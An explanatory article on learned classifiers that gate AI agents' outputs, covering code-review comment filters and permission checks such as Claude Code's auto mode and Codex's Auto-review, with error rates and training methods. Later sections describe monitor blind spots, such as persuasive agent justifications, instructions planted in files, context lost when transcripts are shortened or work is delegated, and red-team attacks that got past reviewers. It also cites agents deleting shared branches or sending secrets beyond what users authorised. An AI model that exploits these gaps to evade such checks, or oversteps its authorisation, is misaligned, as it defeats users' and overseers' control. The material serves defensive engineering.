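# Learned classifiers that decide which of an AI agent's outputs go out: what they suppress and how to audit them

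## What is an output gate, and what does it decide?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by writing text and calling tools, for example to search files, run commands or send messages. An output gate checks what the agent has written before it takes effect. A second model, usually a smaller one, evaluates each draft, and a rule turns the result into an action: send the draft, change it, stop it or ask a person. Software companies use these gates on AI code reviewers' comments and coding agents' commands, and the best measurements come from those two uses.

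Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to review a colleague's pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and to "clean up old branches" (side copies of the code left over from earlier work). On each turn, the agent reads the request and whatever its tools have returned so far, then writes its next step. A program carries out that step and adds the result to what the agent reads on the next turn. On one turn, the agent drafts a comment saying that the function `parse_date` returns nothing when it receives an empty string, and that the code that calls it does not check for that. A few turns later, it drafts a shell command (an instruction to the operating system) that would delete every branch on the shared server whose name matches a pattern. The output gate acts after the agent writes a step and before the program carries it out, so no colleague has read the comment and no branch has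 been deleted.

The branch deletion example comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering post about the permission check in its coding agent, and is adapted from the company's internal incident log.

### The parts of a gate

An output gate consists of a critic and a rule. The critic is a model that judges a candidate output, which is a draft the agent has not yet sent or run, and the rule acts on that judgement. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a full version for actions. At each step, its guard takes in the proposed action, the agent's current observation, the history of earlier observations and actions, and a body of safety rules. It returns a safe-or-unsafe flag, a list of the rules violated and a written explanation. Many critics read much less and return a single number or word.

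If the critic returns a number, the gate needs a threshold, the score at which it acts. At the software company Atlassian, a critic scores each comment from an AI code reviewer from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to make the author change the code, and the reviewer posts only comments that clear the threshold. Atlassian chose the threshold by A/B testing, trying different settings on different groups of users. A critic that answers in words can also supply a score. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's safety classifier to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability the model gives to that first word serves as the score.

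An output gate can pass or block an output, and some gates can also modify it. Gitar, which sells an AI code reviewer, gives an example in which the agent writes a technically correct finding, then adds a sentence about which internal agent will handle the matter next. The gate deletes that sentence and posts the rest. An agent can also continue its task after a block. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a browsing agent in which a planning model proposes each action and a separate "User Alignment Critic" approves or vetoes it. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.

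Sometimes the critic produces no verdict, because it times out or its reply is too malformed for the surrounding program to read. Whoever builds the gate has to decide what happens then. Gitar's gate fails open, so comments go out unfiltered, because the company would rather post something imperfect than lose real feedback. The test set-up in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fails closed, so it executes an operation only if it receives a readable "allow".

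Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain why OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a second model review its actions instead of checking its own work. Training pushes the main agent towards finishing the task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A separate reviewer has a narrower job, and its policy is easier to test separately.

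### Harmful, authorised, worth sending

A critic can judge whether a draft is harmful, whether it is authorised (someone entitled to allow this action has allowed it here), and whether it is worth sending. Permission gates check the first two and quality gates check the third. A good result on one check is weak evidence about the others.

Llama Guard checks whether a text falls into any of the harm categories listed in its instructions, such as violence and hate, criminal planning, and illegal weapons. The comment about `parse_date` and the command that deletes branches don't fall into any of these categories.

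The text of the command does not show whether the developer wanted those branches deleted. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in company settings, defines its authorisation label as a function A(a, r, W, P) that takes the value 0 or 1, where a is the operation, r the request and conversation, W the complete state of the world and P the organisation's rules. Because the label depends on W, the same request can be allowed in one world and prohibited in another, and a critic that reads only the request must get one of the two wrong. An operation counts as a violation exactly when its governing condition is false, whether or not the agent checked first.

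Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* that the field has mostly asked whether content looks harmful, when it should have asked whether the action was authorised. One of them reviewed all 45 attack tasks in two well-known test suites, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and came up with an ordinary reason for a user to request the same action in every task. For example, moving $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 looks like evasion, but the user could be making a down payment under a daily transfer limit. These explanations are one author's suggestions, and the exercise does not show how often they are true. It does show that content alone cannot establish whether an action was authorised, although it can make an innocent explanation more or less likely.

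They break authorisation into four checks: who issued the command, whether the overall task has approval, whether this particular action serves the task, and whether information stays within its proper boundaries. The third is easy to overlook. An agent with permission to fix a full disk might erase the production database. It would still be pursuing its task, but the erasure is far outside what anyone meant by freeing up space. Anthropic's instructions to its classifier make the same distinction between an action the user authorised and one merely related to the user's goal. By that distinction, "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch delete.

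Jing and colleagues measured the gap between harm and authorisation directly. They wrote fifty scenarios, each placing one fixed operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The evidence permits the operation in two contexts, for example because a delegation is active, and forbids it in the other two, for example because the delegation has been revoked. A critic that always allows or always blocks therefore scores half. On the 160 test cases, Qwen3Guard, a content-safety model that kept its own harm categories, let through all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. The experimenters included it as a control, and the result is not a defect, since its categories cover harms such as hate speech rather than whether a refund is authorised. Two other models that received an authorisation policy, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, got all 160 right, so a critic can judge authorisation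 when it is given the policy and the evidence. *StepGuard* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on other tests, where content-oriented guards generally struggled when a judgement depended on tool use and earlier steps.

A draft can be harmless and authorised but still waste the reader's time. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks that Atlassian applies in sequence to code review comments. A language model first checks that the comment fits the code change. A smaller classifier then checks whether the comment is likely to lead to a fix, because factually correct comments can still be vague or trivial. The paper's examples include "Add a blank line here" and "Good job!".

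An action can also be fully authorised but judged harmful, and the two big permission gates handle this conflict differently. Trębacz and colleagues have theirs approve nominally risky actions if the user has explicitly requested them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which the classifier should never approve and which include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave the mode or run the command by hand.

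### Counting the errors

To score a gate, someone has to specify the right decision for each output, called the reference label. For Atlassian's filter, the label is whether the author later changed the line the comment was about. For *DEPUTYBENCH*, it is the function A. Comparing the label with the gate's decision gives four cases.

| | Gate stops the output | Gate lets the output through |
|---|---|---|
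| **Unacceptable output** | correct block (CB) | miss (M) |
| **Acceptable output** | false block (FB) | correct pass (CP) |

Four rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- miss rate = M / (M + CB), the share of unacceptable outputs that the gate lets through
- false-block rate = FB / (FB + CP), the share of acceptable outputs that the gate stops
- precision of blocks = CB / (CB + FB), the share of blocked outputs that deserved it
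- base rate = (M + CB) / (M + CB + FB + CP), the share of all outputs that are unacceptable

The false-block rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the gate blocks, while the precision of blocks is the share of blocked outputs that are unacceptable. False blocks worsen both measures, but how much the two differ depends on the base rate of unacceptable outputs.

Published precision and recall figures can't always be compared directly, because studies differ in which result they count as positive. Work on permission gates usually treats "block" as the positive result, so a miss is a false negative and a false block is a false positive. Work on comment filters tends to treat a good comment as the positive instead. For example, Atlassian writes that its early filters gained precision and lost recall. Precision here is the share of posted comments that were good, CP / (CP + M), and the lost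 recall is the good comments that were never posted, which the table counts as false blocks.

Unusable decisions can make a gate look more accurate than it is. In one run by Jing and colleagues, a small model asked for a structured review let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but it correctly rejected only 22 of them. The other 58 were stopped only because the program could not read the model's reply. An edited comment, or a question put to a person, doesn't clearly count as either let through or stopped, so whoever counts the outputs has to choose a convention beforehand. They also have to say whether the total includes every output or only those that reached the critic.

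Moving a given critic's threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks, or the reverse, and the better balance depends on what the critic is deciding. OpenAI accepts that its AI code reviewer will find somewhat fewer problems in return for fewer wrong comments, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool. Anthropic instructs the first stage of its permission check to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged.

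### Other safeguards

An output gate is usually one of several controls. OpenAI (2026) describes those its own staff use when running Codex. A sandbox limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, whatever the agent drafts. Fixed rules match the opening words of a command, so one that starts with `gh pr view`, which displays a pull request, runs without approval. Auto-review, the learned gate, judges requests to step outside the sandbox. Logs of prompts, approvals and results let the security team reconstruct an incident after the damage is done.

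Unlike a learned critic, an allowlist of fixed rules gives the same answer every time and can be read by anyone. But the rules match only a command's wording, not its effect. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python`, for example, allows any Python program. OpenAI's documentation for Auto-review advises against rules that broad. Anthropic suspends them while its gate is on, because the commands they cover would otherwise never reach the classifier. Auto-review also checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it cannot stop a harmful action inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues describe using a learned gate as giving up determinism for expressivity, and they do not expect such gates to provide guarantees.

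Training the agent also differs from gating, because it changes what the agent drafts. The same classifier can serve both purposes. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) used safety and quality classifiers to discard and rank candidate replies while Google's dialogue model was running, which is gating. They also used them to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000, and trained the model further on what remained.

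### History

Output gates are older than today's agents. In 2022, LaMDA dropped every candidate reply whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest, giving sensibleness three times the weight of specificity or interestingness. Llama Guard followed in 2023 as a general safety classifier for conversations, with weights that any developer could download. By 2025, Chen and colleagues were arguing that such filters moderate content but overlook dangers that emerge only over a sequence of actions, and they built a guard for agents. Google announced Chrome's critic in December 2025. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026, and in August 2026 Anthropic made its permission gate the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code.

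### How small is small?

Model size is usually given in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The smallest models are encoders, which read a text and return a label or score without writing anything. ModernBERT, the encoder that Atlassian's comment filter is built on, comes in versions of 149 million and 395 million parameters, according to *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024). Compact language models are larger. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, StepGuard has 4 billion, and *UniGuard* (2026) compares a 0.6-billion model with guards of up to 8 billion. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current guard models at 1 to 9 billion, a range that excludes the 0.6-billion models, and says they need a graphics processor to answer at a usable speed.

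The permission gates in Claude Code and Codex are not small in this sense, since both run on general-purpose language models. Claude Code's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's post, and Codex's Auto-review launched on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. They belong here because their makers have published error rates from real use, while most small guards have only benchmark scores. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both spotting risk and working out what the user intended, so a small critic in the same position would probably have higher error rates than these.

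## How is a small critic built and trained?

Most small critics start as a general model already trained on text. A developer collects examples labeled with the right decision, then fine-tunes the model, adjusting it until its scores agree with those labels. Published critics differ most in where the labels come from. Some developers use what people did after reading a comment or how they voted on it. Others pay annotators, use a second model to label the examples, or write a policy instead of using labels.

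### Training on what developers did next

Atlassian built its comment ranker to replace hand-made filters, such as one that sorted comments into categories and posted only some of them. The ranker takes only the comment's text as input, though Atlassian lists the code, the file type and the pull request description as possible additions. A comment is labelled 1 if the author later changed the line it was on, and 0 otherwise. Atlassian's engineers produced more than 53,000 labelled comments this way through their normal work.

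The model is trained in a standard way. A tokenizer turns the comment into a sequence of numbers, the encoder ModernBERT turns that sequence into a numerical summary, and a small added layer turns the summary into the comment's score, p. The training program compares p with the label y, calculates how much each of the model's weights contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Training makes several passes through the data and takes a few hours on graphics processors. Atlassian then tests the model on comments it kept out of the training data.

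Atlassian doesn't name its measure of error, but the usual one for a yes-or-no label is binary cross-entropy. Over N comments it is

L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

Each comment's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If the author changed the line, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

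This loss also makes the score an estimate of how often authors changed the line after comments worded like this one. Suppose 100 comments have identical wording, and authors changed the line after 40 of them. A critic that reads only the comment has to give all 100 the same score, p, and the average loss, −[0.4 log p + 0.6 log(1 − p)], is lowest at p = 0.4. Such a critic can't distinguish a correct warning about a missing value from a mistaken one with the same wording.

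With the ranker running, 40 to 45% of posted comments led to a change, compared with about 45% of comments by human engineers. The reviewer's coverage stayed about the same. Atlassian gives no rate for the period before the ranker, so the size of the improvement is unknown. For one week in July 2025, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report a slightly lower rate of 38.7%, compared with 44.45% for human comments.

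The researchers also removed each of Atlassian's two checks in turn and measured how many of the reviewer's comments matched human comments on the same code. Without the ranker, the share of comments in the right place fell by 20 percentage points, and the share that matched in both place and meaning by 15. Removing the other check, in which GPT-4o-mini judges whether the comment fits the code, made almost no difference. The 15-point drop is hard to reconcile with another figure in the paper, that only 4% of comments matched in both respects after filtering. The finding that the ranker mattered more is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

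Atlassian trained the first version of the ranker on about 10,000 comments from a limited set of repositories (code projects). When it extended the reviewer to all its repositories, the share of comments that led to a change fell from about 40% to about 33%. The share returned to about 40% after Atlassian retrained the ranker on the 53,000 comments from all of them.

The rate held steady, however, when Atlassian switched the model that writes the comments from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 3.5, even though the ranker had been trained only on GPT-4o's comments. It also held steady within categories such as bugs and readability. Atlassian concludes that the ranker's performance depends little on which model wrote the comments. That may be right, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and better comments from Sonnet 3.5 could have offset worse filtering.

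### Votes on similar comments

*How to Make LLMs Shut Up* (Gupta, 2024) describes how, after two failed attempts, Greptile, a start-up that sells an AI code reviewer, built a working filter without training a model. The reviewer would leave as many as ten comments on a pull request with 20 changes, and developers had started to ignore all of them. Greptile went through its past comments and judged 19% good, 2% wrong and 79% "nits", meaning true remarks that the developer did not care about.

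Greptile first rewrote the reviewer's instructions, but every version that produced fewer nits also produced fewer critical comments. Adding examples of good and bad comments made the results worse, because the model picked up superficial features of the examples. Greptile then gave a model each comment and the code change, had it rate the comment's severity from 1 to 10, and dropped everything below 7. The ratings were close to random, and the extra step made the reviewer very slow. Greptile considered fine-tuning but rejected it because of cost, speed and the prospect of being tied to one model.

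The filter that worked uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which equals 1 when they point the same way. Greptile stored embeddings of each team's past comments along with how the developers had responded. When the reviewer drafts a new comment, the filter counts the stored comments whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold. If D of these drew downvotes and U drew upvotes, the rule is:

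- block the comment if D ≥ 3 and U < 3
- post it in every other case

A comment unlike anything in the store therefore goes out, and a new team gets no filtering until its developers have voted. Each team also ends up with its own standard, which Gupta considers necessary because teams disagree about what counts as a nit.

Within two weeks, the share of comments that existing users addressed before merging their code rose from 19% to more than 55%. If the reviewer kept drafting the same mix of comments, about 19 in every 100 drafts were comments users would address. For those 19 to make up 55% of what was posted, the filter had to block about 65 of the 100 drafts, and more if it also blocked some of the 19.

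Greptile's current documentation describes a system that also compares the first and last commits (saved versions) of each pull request to see which comments the author acted on. It learns to suppress comments on formatting, naming and the order of imports, but comments on security vulnerabilities, memory leaks and infinite loops are exempt. Under the 2024 rule, three downvotes on similar security warnings could have suppressed the next one. The documentation gives no newer figure for how many comments developers address.

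### A second model that checks the first

At ByteDance, the reviewer's mistakes were more often factual. *BITSAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a first model, RuleChecker, that looks for violations of 219 coding rules. RuleChecker once told a developer to remove an underscore from the name `basicInfoInstantHome`, which contains no underscore. Such errors persisted after further fine-tuning and even reinforcement learning, so ByteDance added a second model, ReviewFilter, which reads each draft comment and answers yes or no.

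The labels come from people. Each day, ByteDance samples live comments, usually no more than 10% of them, and annotators mark whether each one is correct. These judgements supply most of ReviewFilter's training data. The model itself is not small, since both stages start from Doubao-Pro, ByteDance's own large language model. What keeps the training cheap is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains only a correction to it:

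W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices that share a dimension of size r, so they contain far fewer numbers than W. ByteDance set r to 128 and α to 256, and trained for five passes over the data.

Sun and colleagues also tested what the filter should write. It could answer with a bare yes or no, reason first and then answer, or answer first and then give reasons. On 400 further examples, with a good comment counted as the positive result, they got these figures:

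| Format of the answer | Precision | Recall | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.27% | 77.50% | 1.7 |
| Reasons, then answer | 65.80% | 81.80% | 31.0 |
| Answer, then reasons | 77.09% | 69.00% | 1.7 |

ByteDance chose to put the answer before the reasons. The program needs only the first word of the reply, so this format is as fast as a bare answer, and training on the reasons raised precision. But the filter also blocks more of the good comments, 31% against 22.5% when it gives only an answer.

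The team tested the second stage by running the reviewer with and without it on 1,397 pieces of code, 767 of which broke a rule. Adding it raised precision from 57.03% to 65.59% and lowered recall, here the share of real violations that the reviewer reported, from 45.50% to 39.77%. (The paper's running text gives the precision figures as 54.50% and 67.12%, without explaining the difference.) Doubao-Pro also scored each comment on whether it agreed with the reference answer.

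Counts inferred from the percentages show the filter's errors more clearly. RuleChecker alone made about 612 comments, of which 349 were right. ReviewFilter removed 147 comments, of which 103 were wrong and 44 were right, so about 70% of its blocks were correct. Its false-block rate was 13% (44 of 349 right comments), but its miss rate was 61% (160 of 263 wrong comments). The effect also varied by subject. For code defects, the filter raised precision by 15 points and lowered recall by 10, while for performance problems it changed neither.

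In live use, precision after the filter rose from 35.6% to a peak of 75% as ByteDance kept retraining both models on fresh annotations. Much of the gain came from better drafts, since RuleChecker's own precision rose from 27.9% to 62.6%.

Human labels of this kind are slow to collect. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani et al., 2025) reports that a team at Meta needed 14 weeks and an average of seven annotators to bring a set of labelled pairs of comments and code fixes to 18,000. The team then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 of these pairs to judge whether a pair was good enough to train on. The model reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.75 on 700 other pairs, and it added 46,000 pairs in less than a day. Meta used this classifier to select training data, not to gate outputs, but anyone building a gate could expand their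 training data the same way.

### Approving and denying actions

Labels for a permission gate are harder to collect, because real examples of harm would require letting agents do damage such as wiping servers. ProCreations trained *auto-1b*, a publicly downloadable encoder with about 1 billion parameters, on 712,000 examples labeled by a model. Its input is the proposed tool call, then the user's request, then the agent's history, so the program cuts history first if the text is too long. It returns a probability that the call should be denied.

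Many of the examples come in pairs of nearly identical calls with opposite labels, where only the user's request or the history explains the difference. These pairs encourage the critic to learn whether a call was authorised rather than whether the command contains alarming words. The test set has the same property. A simple rule that blocks any call containing strings such as `sudo`, which runs a command with full privileges, or `rm -rf`, which deletes files, missed 59.39% of the dangerous calls and blocked 26.83% of the acceptable ones.

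On 3,000 held-out examples, auto-1b had a miss rate of 4.07% and a false-block rate of 3.19%. GPT-5.6-Luna, a much larger general-purpose model, had a miss rate of 4.93% and a false-block rate of 1.38%. auto-1b took about 10 milliseconds per call, compared with about 3 seconds for GPT-5.6-Luna. auto-1b's miss rate was 0.80% when the agent was following instructions planted in something it had read, but 11.43% for destructive operations on files. Its false-block rate rose to 15.84% for medium-length inputs, between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens (word fragments). Compressing its weights to 8-bit numbers to save memory changed about one verdict in 20.

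These figures all come from synthetic examples, and ProCreations has not measured the model on real agent traffic. The training labels and the test follow the same decision rule, so the 96.40% accuracy mostly measures how well the encoder learned that rule. GPT-5.6-Luna was not trained on the rule, which makes the near-tie less impressive than it looks. ProCreations recommends using the model as a first stage that decides the clear cases and sends the rest to a large model.

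In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) has the classifier decide before the agent drafts anything. It reads a description of the task and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending external email, and the agent receives only those. The study directly compares a small trained critic with a large prompted one on a question of authorisation, although the classifier is not an output gate.

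The small critic is RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 500 task descriptions from a fictional company. The label for each is the smallest set of permissions that would do the job. The loss is binary cross-entropy for each permission, with one change:

ℓ = −[ w·y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The weight w, at most 10, makes it costlier to deny a permission that the task needs. Most tasks don't need most permissions, and without the weight a critic could keep its loss fairly low by denying almost everything. Training took about 14 minutes on one modest graphics processor. The large critic is Claude Haiku 4.5, which got the list of permissions and six worked examples in its prompt and no training. On 100 held-out tasks they compare as follows, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

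| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 across permissions | 0.881 | 0.886 |
| Average precision across permissions | 0.897 | 0.842 |
| Tasks granted an unneeded permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied a needed permission | 21% | 11% |

RoBERTa-large and Haiku are level on F1 but make opposite mistakes. RoBERTa-large leaves less for a compromised agent to abuse, while Haiku lets more tasks finish. Noyan had decided in advance that a model for real use must have precision of at least 0.90 and deny fewer than 10% of tasks something they needed. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six threshold settings.

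Noyan concludes that a supervising model doesn't have to grow along with the agent it supervises. The experiment supports this for short task descriptions, written for a fictional company, that the supervising model reads before any work begins. It is weak evidence about judging a command forty steps into a task, where OpenAI's team found that stronger models did better.

### Prompting a model with a written policy

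Haiku's result shows how well a critic can perform without task-specific training. The developer writes a prompt describing what to allow and what to stop, and a general-purpose model applies it to each draft. Changing the policy requires only editing the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned encoder needs new labels and another round of training. The safety classifiers described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* are Claude models, each prompted or fine-tuned to detect one type of violation.

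Prompted critics have had uneven results. Greptile's severity ratings were nearly random and Atlassian's GPT-4o-mini check added little, while two of the models in Jing and colleagues' test applied an authorisation policy without error. Model age probably explains part of the difference, since the two disappointing critics ran on models from 2024. The questions also differed. A critic can find out whether a delegation is still active from the material it reads, but that material doesn't show whether a particular team will find a remark petty unless somebody has written down the team's tastes.

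Noyan points out that when a prompted critic runs on another company's model, an update by the provider may also shift the balance between the two kinds of error without the operator's knowledge or consent. A fine-tuned encoder is a fixed file, so it gives the same scores until someone replaces it.

### Reusing the generator's own computation

All of these critics read the draft from scratch, although the model that wrote it has already done much of that work. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. In its simplest form it computes

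p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are the values that training sets, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training can use the same cross-entropy loss and the same kinds of labels as an encoder. Because h already exists, a probe of this form adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. Only someone with access to the model's internals can build one, however, which rules out a company that rents its model over the internet.

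A probe uses so little compute that it can run on everything, with a more compute-intensive critic behind it. Anthropic has studied this arrangement for its misuse classifiers. A lightweight first stage clears inputs that are almost certainly safe, and a dedicated classifier based on its largest model examines the rest. Candidates for the first stage included probes that keep a moving average across tokens and a method that appends a classification question to text the main model has already processed.

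Anthropic now uses that last idea. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's replies that asks it to assess the conversation. Claude answers with a short record of whether the user may have requested something harmful, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, plus a one-sentence explanation. The KV cache still holds the intermediate results from processing the conversation, so the only extra computation is reading the instruction and generating a few tokens.

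Self-assessment runs after the reply, so it can monitor for misuse but can't block the reply. With Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the reference labels come from another model, the 78% measures agreement with that model, not the share of all misuse found. Since June 2026 the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which suggests that self-assessment is right in some of the cases where the two disagree.

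Zhang and colleagues' use of self-assessment doesn't test OpenAI's argument for a separate reviewer. They ask Claude mainly about what the user wanted, whereas a coding agent that has just deleted the wrong branches would have to report on its own actions.

### What each source of labels favours

The choice of training labels can change whether a critic passes a comment, as an example from ByteDance shows. The reviewer objected to a "magic number", an unnamed 100 in the code. The objection was correct under Go coding standards, but the developer gave it a thumbs-down. An annotator who checks facts would mark the comment as good, so a critic trained on such labels would learn to pass it. ByteDance's developers changed the code after only 18.9% of comments about magic numbers, so a critic trained on Atlassian's label would learn to score them low. Greptile's filter would post the comment until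 the team had downvoted three like it.

ByteDance considers dropping a rule if annotators find that its comments are usually correct but developers rarely act on them. After the company began removing weak rules, the share of comments on Go code followed by a code change rose to 26.7%, compared with 35 to 46% for human reviewers.

Labels based on later changes also favour whatever is easy to fix, and they exist only for comments that somebody saw. At ByteDance, developers changed the code after 31.5% of comments on spelling errors but only 18.9% of those on errors in algorithms or business logic. Comments on logic are more likely to be wrong, and correct ones may take longer to act on, so the gap doesn't show that developers cared more about spelling. The label doesn't record why the code did or didn't change, so a critic trained on it would tend to score spelling comments higher. Atlassian's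 *Developer productivity improved with Rovo Dev* reports that comments on readability, bugs and maintainability were among those the company's engineers resolved most often.

Labels written by a model reflect how that model applies the rules, including its mistakes, and a test set labelled by the same model will count those mistakes as correct answers. Human review can catch them. A language model also wrote the labels for Noyan's tasks, but experts then labelled tasks independently, and their labels matched the model's almost perfectly (Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.967). ProCreations reports no comparable check for auto-1b.

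## What does the gate see, and what happens when it blocks?

A critic can apply its policy or training only to what the surrounding program gives it. Products differ in what they give the critic and in what they do after it blocks an action. Claude Code's gate, auto mode, has the fullest public documentation, so it is a good example for following one action from start to finish.

### One command through auto mode

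The developer asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent has drafted a command that would delete every matching branch on the shared server. Claude Code first compares the command with the user's own rules. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, these rules apply before the classifier is involved: a matching deny rule stops a command, an allow rule usually lets it run, and an ask rule prompts the user. If no rule matches, Claude Code approves actions that only read data and most edits to files in the working directory, since the developer can review those edits through version control. Deleting branches on a server is neither, so the command goes to the classifier.

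The classifier works in two stages, and most actions never reach the second. In the first, a model is told to err towards blocking and answers with a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. After a "no", the command runs. After a "yes", Claude Code sends the model the same prompt with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. The model has already processed and cached nearly all of that prompt, so most of the second stage's computation goes to the reasoning.

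The second (reasoning) stage can release an action that the first stage flagged, but it can't block one that the first stage let through, so adding it can only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate. In Anthropic's tests, the false-block rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, while the miss rate on real dangerous actions rose from 6.6% to 17%. These rates imply that the second stage released about 95% of the acceptable actions that the first stage had flagged, along with about 11% of the dangerous ones.

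Both stages apply the same written policy, and Anthropic's configuration guide gives the order in which the rules apply. Hard denies block an action whatever the user wants. Soft denies cover destructive actions that a user might reasonably request. A listed exception or a user message describing the exact action can lift a soft deny. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't mention deleting anything from the shared server, so that deletion stays blocked. A message asking the agent to delete specific, named branches from the server could lift the block, but only for that deletion unless the user made the approval a standing one.

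### Why the classifier reads so little

In the original design, Claude Code's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's prose because an agent can write a persuasive but wrong justification, such as that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier. It leaves out tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive through them, in a web page or a file.

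The classifier can often block a harmful action without seeing what prompted it. Suppose a file tells the agent to send `.env`, which typically holds passwords and keys, to an outside web address, and the agent obeys. The classifier never sees that instruction, but it can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for it.

The classifier has no access to provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent drafts a command to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier can't distinguish an identifier the agent got from a query from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against planted instructions. Some default rules work around it. For instance, the classifier blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command names the folder only through a variable whose value doesn't appear in the transcript.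 The agent can clear the block by writing out the path.

The classifier did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised when Anthropic also gave it the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic attributes this to the shorter transcript being easier to read and containing less of the agent's framing. With tool calls alone, the classifier had its lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The set contained only 52 actions and Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, so they show at most which inputs worked better.

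*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that removing the user's instructions increased misses, whereas in Anthropic's test it reduced them. The paper tests a monitor for violations that build up over several steps. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 violations (86%) and raised false alerts in 5 of 120 acceptable cases (4%). Without the user's task policy, it caught only 37.5% of violations and raised false alerts in 12.5% of acceptable cases. The results probably differ because the user's words set restrictions here, which a monitor needs in order to detect breaches, but gave permissions in Anthropic's test, which a critic needs in order to avoid blocking too much.

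Anthropic has since given the classifier some more information. It now reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status`, which lists uncommitted changes, and shows the classifier whether there are any. Claude Code also checks whether the destination of a push (an upload of code) is public, private or trusted. Because Claude Code runs both checks itself, the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

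This extra context seems to have helped. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by adding context. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

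Even the user's messages can be incomplete or misleading. The classifier rereads the transcript at every check, so if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the user's "don't push" message, the classifier no longer sees that restriction. When the main agent delegates part of a task to a subagent, the main agent's instructions replace the user's message in the subagent's transcript, which makes the work look fully authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier on the task before the subagent starts, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It runs the classifier again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read has redirected it.

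### Critics that read more

OpenAI gives its reviewer more material. According to *Auto-review*, the documentation for the gate in Codex, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. A reviewer with these inputs could see the query that returned job `abc123`. But it also reads the kinds of text that Anthropic removes because they might mislead a critic. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but don't say which inputs were responsible.

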